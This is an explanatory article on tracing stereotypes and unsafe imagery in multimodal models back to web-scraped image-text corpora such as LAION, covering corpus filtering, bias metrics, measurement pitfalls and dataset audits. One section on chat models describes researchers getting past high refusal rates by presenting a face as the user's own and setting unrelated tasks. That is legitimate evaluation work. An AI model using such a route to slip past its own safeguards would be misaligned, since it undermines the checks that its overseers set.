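# Tracing harmful associations in multimodal models to web-scraped image-text data

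## How image-text corpora are built and what it means to trace a behaviour to them

Multimodal models are machine-learning systems that handle both images and text. They include CLIP models, which score how well a picture and a sentence match; text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which generate a picture from a written prompt; and chat models that accept photographs along with questions. Nearly all of them learn from image-text pairs, each made up of an image and the text that accompanied it on a web page. They need a collection, or corpus, of hundreds of millions of pairs, sometimes billions, and nobody looks through it before training starts.

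Multimodal models learn some harmful associations, which link either a group of people to a demeaning or stereotyped concept, or a prompt to unsafe imagery. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the text-to-image model Imagen was prompted for clip art of a manager talking to a secretary, it drew the managers as men and the secretaries as women. Other prompts yield gore or pornography. The usual explanation is that these associations come from the training data. That is often at least partly right, but it can mean several different things, and checking it requires some knowledge of how a corpus is built and how training uses it.

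### From web page to training pair

OpenAI trained the original CLIP model on 400 million image-text pairs. It collected them by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The company released the model but not the corpus, so outsiders cannot search it for the source of a behaviour. Tracing therefore depends on open substitutes. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) names the lists published by the non-profit LAION as the most common choice for reproducing CLIP.

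*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest of these lists, which starts from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of about 3 billion web pages roughly every month. LAION's software finds the image tags in each page's code and keeps those with alt text, the short description that browsers show when an image does not load and that screen readers read aloud to blind users. It detects the language of the text, downloads the image, and then drops pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with redundant and potentially malicious files.

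The remaining pairs are very noisy, because many site owners neglect alt text or write it for search engines. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1 per cent of home-page images had no alt text, and 10.9 per cent of those that had some carried words such as "blank". LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to select the usable pairs. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers (a vector, or embedding) and the text into another. The cosine similarity between the two vectors runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when they point in more nearly the same direction. For the earlier LAION-400M dataset, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) discarded every pair below 0.3, a cut-off they chose by inspecting samples. LAION-5B used 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for other languages. That step alone removed about 90 per cent of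 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

A corpus made this way reflects the judgements of the model that filtered it, which was trained on data that nobody outside OpenAI can see. A skew in the corpus therefore may not exist on the web. Hong and colleagues reran the filter on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, an unfiltered collection that the DataComp project built in much the same way. In a sample of about 11,000 images with a single detected face, there were 42.1 per cent more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9 per cent more afterwards. The gender labels came from Amazon's face-analysis software, which makes mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a second labelling method found a smaller gap in the same direction.

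LAION publishes links to images rather than the images themselves. Each entry holds an image's address, its text, its dimensions, the similarity score, and two more scores from detectors for watermarks and sexual content. Schuhmann and colleagues tried to filter out illegal material but deliberately kept offensive images and tagged them, so that each user could decide what to exclude. The sexual-content tag applies to about 3 per cent of the total. LAION withdrew the list in December 2023, after an outside researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and later issued a cleaned version. Links stop working as pages are taken down, so two laboratories that both train on "LAION-400M" do not train on exactly the same data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a copy downloaded in September 2022 that contained 90.7 per cent of the original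 pairs.

These lists are still in use, though increasingly for their images alone. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) uses pictures from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, with new captions written by another model, Qwen3-VL, and some of the better original captions. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a text-to-image model whose training data include the cleaned LAION release. Where an image has both an original and a machine-written caption, the two are mixed 20 to 80. The wording from which a model learned a stereotype may therefore come from the captioning model rather than from any web page.

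### What training does with a pair

A CLIP model has two halves, an image encoder and a text encoder, which place images and texts in one shared space. Training proceeds in batches, and Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch the model compares every image with every caption, and a loss function measures how far it is from matching each image to its own caption. In the notation of *VeCLIP* (2023), slightly simplified, the loss for image *i* is

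L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) ÷ Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ) ]

Here s_ik is the cosine similarity between image *i* and caption *k*, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training lowers the average of the two terms.

This example uses invented numbers to apply the formula to a batch of three image-text pairs, with a temperature of 0.1. One image shows a woman in hospital scrubs. The fraction inside the logarithm is the share of the match that each caption receives, and the shares add up to 1.

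| Caption | Similarity before | Share before | Similarity after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse on a hospital ward" (its own) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| "red bicycle for sale" | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| "bowl of tomato soup" | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Before the update, the loss for this image is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. Training pulls the image and the nurse caption together in proportion to 0.33, the difference between that caption's probability and 1. It also pushes the image and each wrong caption apart in proportion to the wrong caption's probability, which is 0.24 for the bicycle and 0.09 for the soup. If a few such steps produce the similarities in the fourth column, the loss falls to about 0.11.

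The encoder produces one vector for the whole picture and one for the whole caption, so this calculation associates the word "nurse" with everything in view, including the person's face, hair and apparent sex, rather than specifically with the scrubs. If the picture shows several people, it associates the word with all of them. A courtroom photograph captioned "murder suspect appears in court" may show the suspect, a lawyer and two guards, and the loss does not distinguish among them.

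One such pair has little effect, because in other batches the murder caption will be a wrong answer for pictures of similar-looking people, and training will then push the caption and those pictures apart. A lasting association comes from an imbalance across many pairs. If crime words accompany pictures of men more often than the number of men in the corpus would predict, a male appearance becomes useful evidence for a crime caption. Such imbalances can form easily because a caption about people usually accompanies a picture of only one gender. Girrbach and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of the LAION-400M images with clearly visible people show both men and women.

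A model can also learn an association indirectly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that a CLIP model may still associate pilots with men even if the word "pilot" appears equally often with men and women in the corpus, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere. A search of the captions for "pilot" would show no imbalance.

### More than one place for an association to sit

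A text-to-image model works from an encoded version of its prompt. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) presents Imagen, in which a text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors. A second network, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using those vectors at each step, until an image is left. It learns to do this by restoring captioned images to which noise has been added. The text encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change during this training. Imagen's encoder, T5-XXL, had already been trained on text alone. Stable Diffusion usually uses a CLIP text encoder, and MOSS-Image uses a frozen language model, Qwen3.5-9B. The finished system therefore depends on at least two sets of training data, and the image-text corpus that its developers name may be only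 one of them.

There is evidence that both the text encoder and the image network contribute to gender bias. *LightFair* (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion, the text encoder's vector for "CEO" lies closer to pictures of men and its vector for "nurse" closer to pictures of women. Across 80 occupations, a larger gap in distance went with a stronger gender skew in the generated images, and the image network widened the gap further. The model itself generated the reference pictures, so these distances don't measure the encoder alone. But *Generated Bias* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024), which introduced separate measures for the stages of such systems, also concluded that the diffusion stage adds gender bias of its own.

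For unsafe imagery, the best evidence comes from swapping the text encoder. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-image model after removing every image that a safety classifier flagged. On a set of mostly provocative prompts, 16.6 per cent of its outputs were still unsafe. With the same training images but SafeCLIP, a text encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, the figure was 9.6 per cent.

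Chat models that accept images have a similar split. In the common open design, an image encoder, often the image half of a CLIP model, turns the photograph into vectors. A small connecting network converts these into the form in which a language model represents words, and the language model writes the answer. Developers then train the whole system on examples of questions about images. Suppose such a model describes a photograph of a Black man as threatening. The image encoder may have placed faces like his near words for crime, or the language model may have learned the stereotype from text and reproduce it once it has the information that the man is Black. A simple check is to replace the photograph with a written description and ask the same question. If the reply is the same, the image-text corpus is no longer the obvious source of the stereotype.

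### Stereotypes and unsafe imagery

The two kinds of harmful association leave different traces in a corpus. A stereotype links a group to a concept, and it can arise from image-text pairs that are individually harmless, such as accurately captioned photographs of female nurses. The harm comes from the proportions of such pairs in the corpus, which a classifier that processes one image at a time cannot detect. Unsafe imagery, by contrast, is a property of single pictures. Friedrich and colleagues sort it into nine categories: hate and humiliation, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. Researchers can find, count and delete unsafe images, but the results depend heavily on the classifier. Four safety classifiers applied to the same model's output gave unsafe rates from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent.

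The two kinds also appear under different conditions. Stereotypes appear when an innocent prompt leaves a detail open, as when a request for a CEO produces a man. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, harmless prompts produced unsafe images about 1 per cent of the time regardless of how much unsafe material the training data held. The amount made a difference only when the prompt was itself unsafe. Some material belongs to both kinds, for instance when the name of a nationality mostly accompanies sexualised pictures of women in a corpus. Deleting the explicit images would then change the stereotype too.

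### What "it comes from the data" can mean

The weakest claim is that the corpus contains harmful content, and supporting it requires a count and a baseline. Girrbach and colleagues searched the LAION-400M captions for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching images with the people in the corpus as a whole. Men appeared 57 per cent more often than their overall share would predict, people the software labelled as Black 51 per cent more often, and people it labelled as Middle Eastern 206 per cent more often. For unsafe imagery, the equivalent measure is the share of images that a classifier flags. Researchers need to know the error rate of the labels and take the count from the corpus the model trained on, or something very close to it, but even a perfect count would not show what the model learned.

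A stronger claim is that corpus statistics predict the behaviour, with more skewed data producing a more biased model. Testing this requires measuring both the data and the model across many concepts or corpora. For some 2,300 words for social roles and occupations, Girrbach and colleagues compared the proportion of women in the matching images with the gender bias of CLIP models trained on the same corpus. The data accounted for between 57 and 71 per cent of the variation in bias between words, depending on the test images, and for about 64 per cent in Stable Diffusion. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the concepts occurred with people who were not white. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared whole models instead of individual words. Among 131 CLIP models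 and 26 corpora, the choice of corpus was the strongest predictor of how biased a model was, while architecture hardly mattered. This result points to the corpus but does not identify which image-text pairs are responsible.

Predicting a model's behaviour from corpus statistics does not show that the corpus caused it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used a text encoder from OpenAI, trained on a closed corpus that presumably has many of the same skews as LAION's, since both come from the web. A match between LAION's statistics and the generated images therefore cannot show which corpus produced the skews in the images. The pilot example raises a further doubt, because a word's own statistics may predict a stereotype that would remain even if those statistics were corrected.

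The strongest claim is the counterfactual one that the model would behave differently without those data. The direct test is to retrain the model on a changed corpus while holding everything else fixed. For unsafe imagery, Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 8 million images, of which 1.2 per cent were unsafe. Removing the unsafe images lowered the unsafe rate from 20.6 to 16.6 per cent, a much larger change than the 0.4-point difference between repeated training runs. For stereotypes, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, some on the original data and some on versions in which gender and occupation were no longer correlated. The rebalanced data weakened the association but did not eliminate it. Most investigators cannot retrain models on this scale, so many use estimates that need less computation, such as influence functions.

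A counterfactual test can contradict what a count suggests. Weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the unsafe images in Friedrich and colleagues' corpus but contributed only 0.8 points of the rise in unsafe output, whereas nudity made up 27.9 per cent and contributed 1.8 points. The test also measures only the effect of the examples it removes. A model that has never seen an unsafe picture may still compose one from safe parts, such as a kitchen knife and a frightened face, and those parts also came from the training data. When 16.6 per cent of outputs remain unsafe after the filtering, the deleted images were not the whole cause, but the rest of the corpus may still have contributed.

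## Measuring the association in the model

To check a complaint such as "the model links this group with crime", an investigator has to choose photographs or names to represent the group, words to represent crime, and another group for comparison. For tracing, scoring each word and each group separately works better than computing a single overall bias score, because the investigator can later search the corpus for captions with the same words and count the people in the matching images.

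### The embedding association test

For CLIP models, researchers often use the embedding association test. It derives from a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from their reaction times as they sort words or pictures. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan replaced the reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors, and others have since extended the test to images. It needs two sets of targets, X and Y, which usually stand for two groups of people, and two sets of attributes, A and B, which stand for two concepts. In the version that Ghate and colleagues used, each target w first receives a score:

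s(w) = c(w, A) − c(w, B)

Here c(w, A) is the mean cosine similarity between the target and the attributes in A, and c(w, B) is the same for B. The score is positive if the target lies closer to A than to B. The effect size d then compares the two groups:

d = (m_X − m_Y) ÷ σ

In this formula, m_X and m_Y are the mean scores of the two groups, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores across both groups. The sets can mix images and text. The following example uses invented similarities. X is three photographs of men, Y is three photographs of women, A is a list of crime words, and B is a list of neutral words.

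| Photograph | Mean similarity to crime words | Mean similarity to neutral words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Man 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Man 3 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Woman 1 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Woman 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Woman 3 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The men's mean score is 0.04 and the women's is 0.01. The six scores have a standard deviation of about 0.024, so d is 0.03 ÷ 0.024, or about 1.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one (Ono, Ross and Saiki, *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, 2026), so 1.2 looks like a strong association between men and crime.

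However, six photographs can produce such a value by chance. To check this, a permutation test divides the same photographs into two groups of three in every possible way. Of the 20 divisions, two (including the real one) give a gap at least as large in the same direction, so the p-value is 0.10, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A high d also does not necessarily mean that the model puts the groups far apart. The formula divides by the spread of the scores, so a tiny but consistent difference can produce a high value.

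### Retrieval and labelling

The association test checks for associations that researchers already suspect. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches more widely, using So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in ten categories such as crime, occupation and religion. The researchers put each word into a short caption, such as "a photo of a" followed by an occupation, and had four CLIP models rank face photographs by their similarity to the caption. The photographs came from FairFace, which has roughly equal numbers of men and women and of seven racial groups. If a model doesn't associate a word with a gender or racial group, the 100 closest faces should therefore be an even mix.

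They also computed a one-caption version of the effect size for each word and group. This is the difference between the caption's mean similarity to the group's faces and its mean similarity to all other faces, divided by the standard deviation of its similarities to all faces. In an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, "terrorist" scored 1.05 for Middle Eastern faces and "felon" scored 0.37 for Black faces. More than half of the faces retrieved for the caption "a photo of a homemaker" were of Indian women, a combination that separate tests for race and gender would have missed.

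Hamidieh and colleagues used normalised entropy to summarise a whole category. It is 1 when every group appears equally often and 0 when only one group appears. A result of 90 men and 10 women gives the same value, 0.47, as a result of 90 women and 10 men, so comparing the model with data requires the shares themselves. Gender skew was strongest for occupations, and racial skew for religion, politics and education. The OpenCLIP model had the least racial skew of the four models and the most gender skew.

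Retrieval can make a modest association look extreme. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped distributions of similarity to a caption, with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart, a small effect. If 100,000 faces were ranked by similarity to the caption, about 73 of the top 100 would come from the group with the higher average. That share is the right measure for an image search engine, whose users see only the top results, but the effect size better describes the association across the group as a whole.

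In zero-shot labelling, the investigator supplies a face and a list of candidate captions, and the model picks the closest caption without being trained for the task. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier audit in which CLIP matched pictures of female astronauts more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut". The measurement is the share of each group's faces that receive a harmful label. This share depends on the list, since adding a harmless caption that fits better can remove a harmful label without any change to the model. Labelling is therefore the right measurement for a deployed system with a fixed set of labels, but a poor one for comparing models that different people have tested with different sets.

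### Generated images

With a text-to-image model, an investigator can generate many pictures from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a CEO" and count how many appear to show men. This doesn't require access to the model's vectors, so it also works for commercial systems. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measures gender and skin tone this way in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, but the models' developers do not publish the training corpora, so investigators cannot trace the results to particular image-text pairs. Tracing also requires comparing the share of men in the generated pictures with their share among CEOs in the training data, although equal shares or the real workforce may be the right baseline for judging fairness.

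For unsafe imagery the corresponding number is the unsafe rate, the share of generated images that a safety classifier flags. This rate depends heavily on the prompts. Friedrich and colleagues used 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, 1,000 for each category of unsafe content. Their model trained without flagged images had an unsafe rate of 1.2 per cent on the safe prompts and 18.3 per cent on the adversarial ones, or 16.6 per cent overall. With equal numbers of safe and adversarial prompts, the overall rate would have been just under 10 per cent. An investigator should therefore report the two rates separately, to distinguish what ordinary users will see by accident from what the model can produce when someone tries.

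Better image quality can also raise the unsafe rate. Friedrich and colleagues found that the rate rose by about 6 percentage points a year among 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026. They point out that newer models produce more realistic images and follow prompts more closely, which can raise measured rates regardless of what the training data contained.

### How the measurements go wrong

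The choice of probe images can change the result. Ramos and colleagues measured 29 CLIP models on 4,614 pictures of people, and then on separate clusters of similar pictures, such as sports scenes or people with guitars. They counted a model as biased if it found the correct caption more often for one group than for another. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on the guitar pictures. The ranking of models clearly resembled the overall ranking only on watermarked pictures, where the correlation for gender was 0.59. Some clusters may have held little more than 100 images, so part of the disagreement may be noise. Even so, a score from one set of portraits is weak evidence about how a model treats people in other settings. Wording can also affect the result, and *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) suggests averaging over several neutral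 phrasings of each statement.

Tests with images and tests with text can show associations in opposite directions. Ghate and colleagues measured how close 131 CLIP models placed different groups to pleasant and unpleasant concepts. On average, the models placed young people closer to the pleasant concepts when words or names represented the groups, but older people closer when photographs did. For race, the usual association of European Americans with pleasantness reversed when the test compared faces with words. The researchers suggest that models represent names typical of older people poorly because those names are rare in text, while a photograph conveys much more about a person. A test that compares faces with words is usually the best match for tracing associations to image-text data, because that data also pairs images with words.

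A significant effect may also come from the geometry of the embedding space. In some models, all vectors point in nearly the same direction. Ono and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.997 between randomly chosen vectors in the language model GPT-2. When they rescaled the embedding spaces of seven text models to spread the vectors evenly, more than 30 per cent of 70 association tests gained or lost significance. They did not test CLIP models, but association tests on those models use the same cosine similarity. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) reports significant biases in some categories of an image association test even for an untrained network with random weights. Running the test on an untrained copy of the model is an easy way to catch such false positives. Another check is to test a harmless association. Ghate and colleagues found that flowers lie closer to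 pleasant concepts than insects do, with average effects above 1 in every combination of images and text they tried, so a test that misses this is probably faulty.

Measurements of generated images rely on labels from another model, which makes its own errors. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, in which commercial gender classifiers were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for more than 30 per cent of darker-skinned women. If 30 of 100 generated doctors are women, and a classifier mistakes 30 per cent of the women for men and 1 per cent of the men for women, it will report about 22 women. If CLIP labels the images, its labels may reflect the same stereotype that is being studied. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) treats gender and race in synthetic images as the perception of the models involved, because the people depicted do not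 exist.

Safety classifiers have similar faults. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that two of three nudity classifiers wrongly flagged artworks depicting women significantly more often than artworks depicting men. A finding that a model sexualises women could therefore come partly from the detector, a risk that *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) acknowledges for its own counts. *UnsafeBench* (2024) also found that several common classifiers recognise unsafe content better in real images than in AI-generated ones. If an investigator applies one of them to both a web corpus and a model's outputs, the two percentages are not directly comparable. Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute rates. The four classifiers that Friedrich and colleagues used produced different rates, but all four gave the lowest rate to the model trained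 on the cleanest data.

### Chat models that refuse to answer

Most bias benchmarks for chat models require the model to judge a person in a photograph, for instance whether she is a CEO or a secretary, and many models now decline. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 prompts from each of four such benchmarks. GPT-5 refused between 49 and 97 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81 and 100 per cent. Open models also refused many. The remaining answers are not a fair sample, and a model that refuses may still have the association.

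To get round the refusals, Hirota and colleagues attached a face photograph as if it were the user's own and set a task unrelated to it. The model had to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer exam questions. None of the five models they checked for refusals declined. The researchers then compared the outputs across the apparent gender and race of the "user". Their bias score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the split between groups is from even, for example in how often the hero of a story is an engineer. They left out the hero's gender, since matching it to the user might be reasonable personalisation.

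All 20 models tested showed some bias. In stories, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race, while the open model InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.0 and 26.5. Averaged over all models and both attributes, scores were 27.2 for stories, 4.7 for explanations and 1.5 for exam questions, so bias increased with the freedom a task allowed. Models' scores on different tasks were at most weakly correlated, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21.

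This method detects associations that refusals would hide, but it measures how a model treats someone who appears to belong to a group. The original complaint was about what a model infers about a stranger in a photograph, and the two need not match. The method also doesn't show whether the stereotype comes from the image-text data or from the language model.

Investigators can also force the model to choose an answer, but the answer can mislead them. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four open models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked to describe the scene, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess male or female in one word, all four called between 88 and 97 per cent of the hairdressers male, although 92 per cent of American hairdressers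 are women. The researchers also compared the models' internal vectors for parts of each image with male and female words. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the vectors were closer to the female words in the middle layers, but this association collapsed towards the output. An investigator who relied on the forced answers would search the corpus for male hairdressers, even though the models' middle layers associated hairdressers with women.

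Even when a chat model answers, small changes in wording can alter the result. In *VIGNETTE* (2025), a bias benchmark for such models, answers to paraphrased questions matched fully in somewhat more than 60 per cent of cases on average. *VIGNETTE* counts this as robust, although a large minority of answers changed. It also sets no general cut-off for a high bias score, because the same score can mean different things for different groups.

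### Whether an embedding association reaches the product

An association in the embedding space harms people only if it affects a system they use. Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other about how often it does.

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) examined retrieval with two CLIP models and BLIP-2, a similar model, without further training. In one experiment they took 1,000 portraits for each of six groups defined by race and gender, some of them blends of several faces, and computed how much closer each portrait lay to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest words from a list of about 20,000, and averaged the pleasantness ratings that people had given to those words. When portraits lay closer to the negative words, the retrieved words were also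 less pleasant. Over 114 such analyses, including some baselines without social groups, the average rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

That figure is less surprising than it looks because both measurements use the same similarities, so a portrait that lies close to positive words will retrieve positive words. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues reply that the relationship is not trivial, since its strength varies between groups and falls as low as 0.51 for Asian men in one test. But their correlations compare items within a model, so they cannot show that a model with a more biased embedding space will yield a more biased product.

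Ramos and colleagues compared whole models, building a chat model from each of ten CLIP models that had similar accuracy but different levels of bias. For each chat model, they trained only the network connecting the CLIP model to the language model, using the same data every time, and kept the other two parts frozen. They then checked whether chat models built from more biased CLIP models gave more biased answers and captions. None of the 28 correlations between bias measures in the CLIP models and in the chat models was significant. The strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06.

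They attribute this to convergence. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 before the connecting network to 0.994 after it. The frozen language model apparently forced all ten spaces into much the same structure, which would leave little of the models' original differences in bias. This explanation is plausible but not proven, since two spaces can be very similar overall and still differ in how they place men and women. The test would also probably have missed a moderate effect, because with ten models a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant.

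The two results are therefore compatible. Retrieval uses the CLIP vectors unchanged, so their associations directly affect the search results, whereas a chat model transforms the vectors and adds a language model with its own associations. Ramos and colleagues also cite earlier work on vision models in which the original bias survived further training only when the new data were scarce or themselves biased. For an image search engine built directly on CLIP, testing the embeddings is a reasonable substitute for testing the product. For a chat model, the investigator should test the finished system and also consider the data used to train the connecting network and the language model as possible sources of any associations found.

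## Auditing what the corpus contains

After measuring an association, such as a CLIP model placing the word "felon" closer to Black faces than to others, an investigator next checks whether the corpus contains a matching imbalance. This requires a copy of the corpus and an automatic detector to find the relevant image-text pairs. Because every detector makes mistakes, the investigator also needs an estimate of its error rate.

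### Getting a copy

The links in these lists decay quickly. The copy of LAION-400M that Girrbach and colleagues used had lost about a tenth of its pairs within about a year of the release. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tried to download 12.8 million images from CommonPool in April 2025, two years after its curators had collected them, and 21.4 per cent of the downloads failed.

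These losses are not quite random. About a fifth of the failed downloads in CommonPool were refusals, which often means that the website had started blocking the download program. The missing images had slightly more faces than the surviving ones, and images whose captions mentioned credit cards or social security numbers failed somewhat more often. An auditor who downloads the images late will therefore tend to undercount material that site owners had reason to remove. Caption counts do not change over time because the list includes the captions, but image counts depend on the download date.

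After withdrawing LAION-5B, LAION released a cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to The Decoder, LAION removed 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material after checking the dataset against lists from partner organisations. That is far too few, out of more than 5 billion pairs, to affect any statistic about gender or race. But models trained before the withdrawal used the original dataset, and nobody can now use the public release to check what illegal images those models were trained on. Re-LAION-5B also comes in two versions, one filtered more strictly than the other, so an auditor counting sexual images has to know which one a developer used.

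Most commercial models have no public list of their training data. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, though models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the types of data, their size in broad bands, the names of the main public datasets, the web domains from which the developer scraped the most content, and the steps taken to remove illegal material. Outsiders can use the summary to check whether a developer trained on LAION and, if so, audit LAION. They can also see whether news sites or stock-photo agencies supplied much of the scraped data. But the summary doesn't list individual images or captions, so it can't show how often the word "nurse" accompanies a picture of a woman.

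### Searching for words

The simplest audit is to search for a word and look at the results. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) did this with LAION-400M soon after its release, using a public search page. Harmless queries such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) returned images from pornographic websites, and some results showed rape. *Crawl the Web, Absorb the Bias*, a summary of the audit, adds that a search for "terrorist" returned Middle Eastern men but nobody in a Ku Klux Klan outfit.

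The search page could have caused some of this, because it used CLIP to rank the images. If CLIP associates Latin American women with pornography, it will put pornographic images at the top even when they are rare in the corpus. Birhane and colleagues therefore searched the captions directly for three words. Among the matching pairs, they counted those whose caption or web address contained one of seven terms, such as "porn" and "sex". They then compared the result with LAION's tag for unsafe images.

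| Word in caption | Matching pairs | Share with one of the seven terms | Share of those that LAION tagged "unlikely" to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |

These figures are hard to interpret, though they look alarming beside LAION's estimate that under 1 per cent of images in the whole dataset were unsafe. The seven terms included "hot" and "adult", and a shop that sells nun costumes will use "adult" for the larger sizes. If the search also matched parts of words, as simple text searches do, it would have found "hot" in "photo", which is common in image addresses. There is no comparison figure for captions in general, or for a word such as "British". Birhane and colleagues took the last column as evidence that LAION's tag was unreliable, but some of the disagreement must come from false matches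 in their own search.

People who inspected the images by eye obtained firmer evidence, which left no doubt that the corpus contained sexual violence and racist slurs. They also found pairs that an image classifier cannot detect because the text is obscene but the picture is innocent. Neither inspection nor word search can provide a reliable total, because people can look at only a few thousand images and a word search misses every image whose caption doesn't mention what it shows.

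### Classifying the captions

A text classifier can score millions of captions without depending on a fixed list of words. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues used one called pysentimiento to compare LAION-400M with LAION-2B. The classifier estimates separate probabilities that a text is hateful, that it targets a particular person or group, and that it is aggressive. The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one, and counted a caption as a failure if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5.

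The failure rate was 0.298 per cent in LAION-400M and 0.344 per cent in LAION-2B, so the larger dataset had 46 more failing captions in every 100,000. These central estimates differ by 15 per cent. The paper reports an increase of nearly 12 per cent, a deliberately cautious figure that compares the upper end of the confidence interval for LAION-400M with the lower end for LAION-2B.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. The difference between the two datasets is statistically solid, but LAION also used a looser CLIP cut-off for the larger dataset, and that dataset may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. The researchers mention both possibilities. A comparison of two corpora cannot separate these causes from size.

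Their comparison of captions with images is more useful for someone cleaning a corpus. About 6 per cent of captions were probably hateful where LAION's image classifier rated the picture as unsafe, compared with 0.24 per cent elsewhere. But removing the roughly 3 per cent of images that the classifier flags would still leave more than half of the captions that pysentimiento classifies as hateful.

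The content of those captions is less clear. The classifier was trained on tweets about women and immigrants, not alt text, and it gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants. Girrbach and colleagues ran the same classifier on all of LAION-400M and found that many of the high-scoring captions were pornographic. *Into the LAION's Den* reports no hand-checked sample from which to estimate how many of the flagged captions are hateful.

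### Matching known illegal images

Child sexual abuse material needs a different method, because in most countries researchers cannot legally collect or view it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), the Stanford Internet Observatory investigation that prompted the withdrawal of LAION-5B, relied mainly on hash matching. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that barely changes when someone resizes or compresses the image. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of images they have confirmed as illegal, so a computer can check a new image against them without anyone having to look at it.

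LAION-5B was too large to check in full, so Thiel began with the entries that LAION's own classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that Thiel examined more than 32 million entries, about half a per cent of the dataset. The Stanford team validated 1,008 images, some of which occurred more than once. Thiel also searched for images close to the matches in CLIP's embedding space and used classifiers to find material not yet on any list. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports a total of more than 3,000 suspected instances and says outside experts confirmed about a third of them.

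Hash matching very rarely produces false alarms, but it misses new images, images that went offline before the check, and images that LAION's classifier wrongly rated as safe. The researchers called their count "a significant undercount". Dividing 1,008 by the size of LAION-5B would therefore give only a minimum for the real rate.

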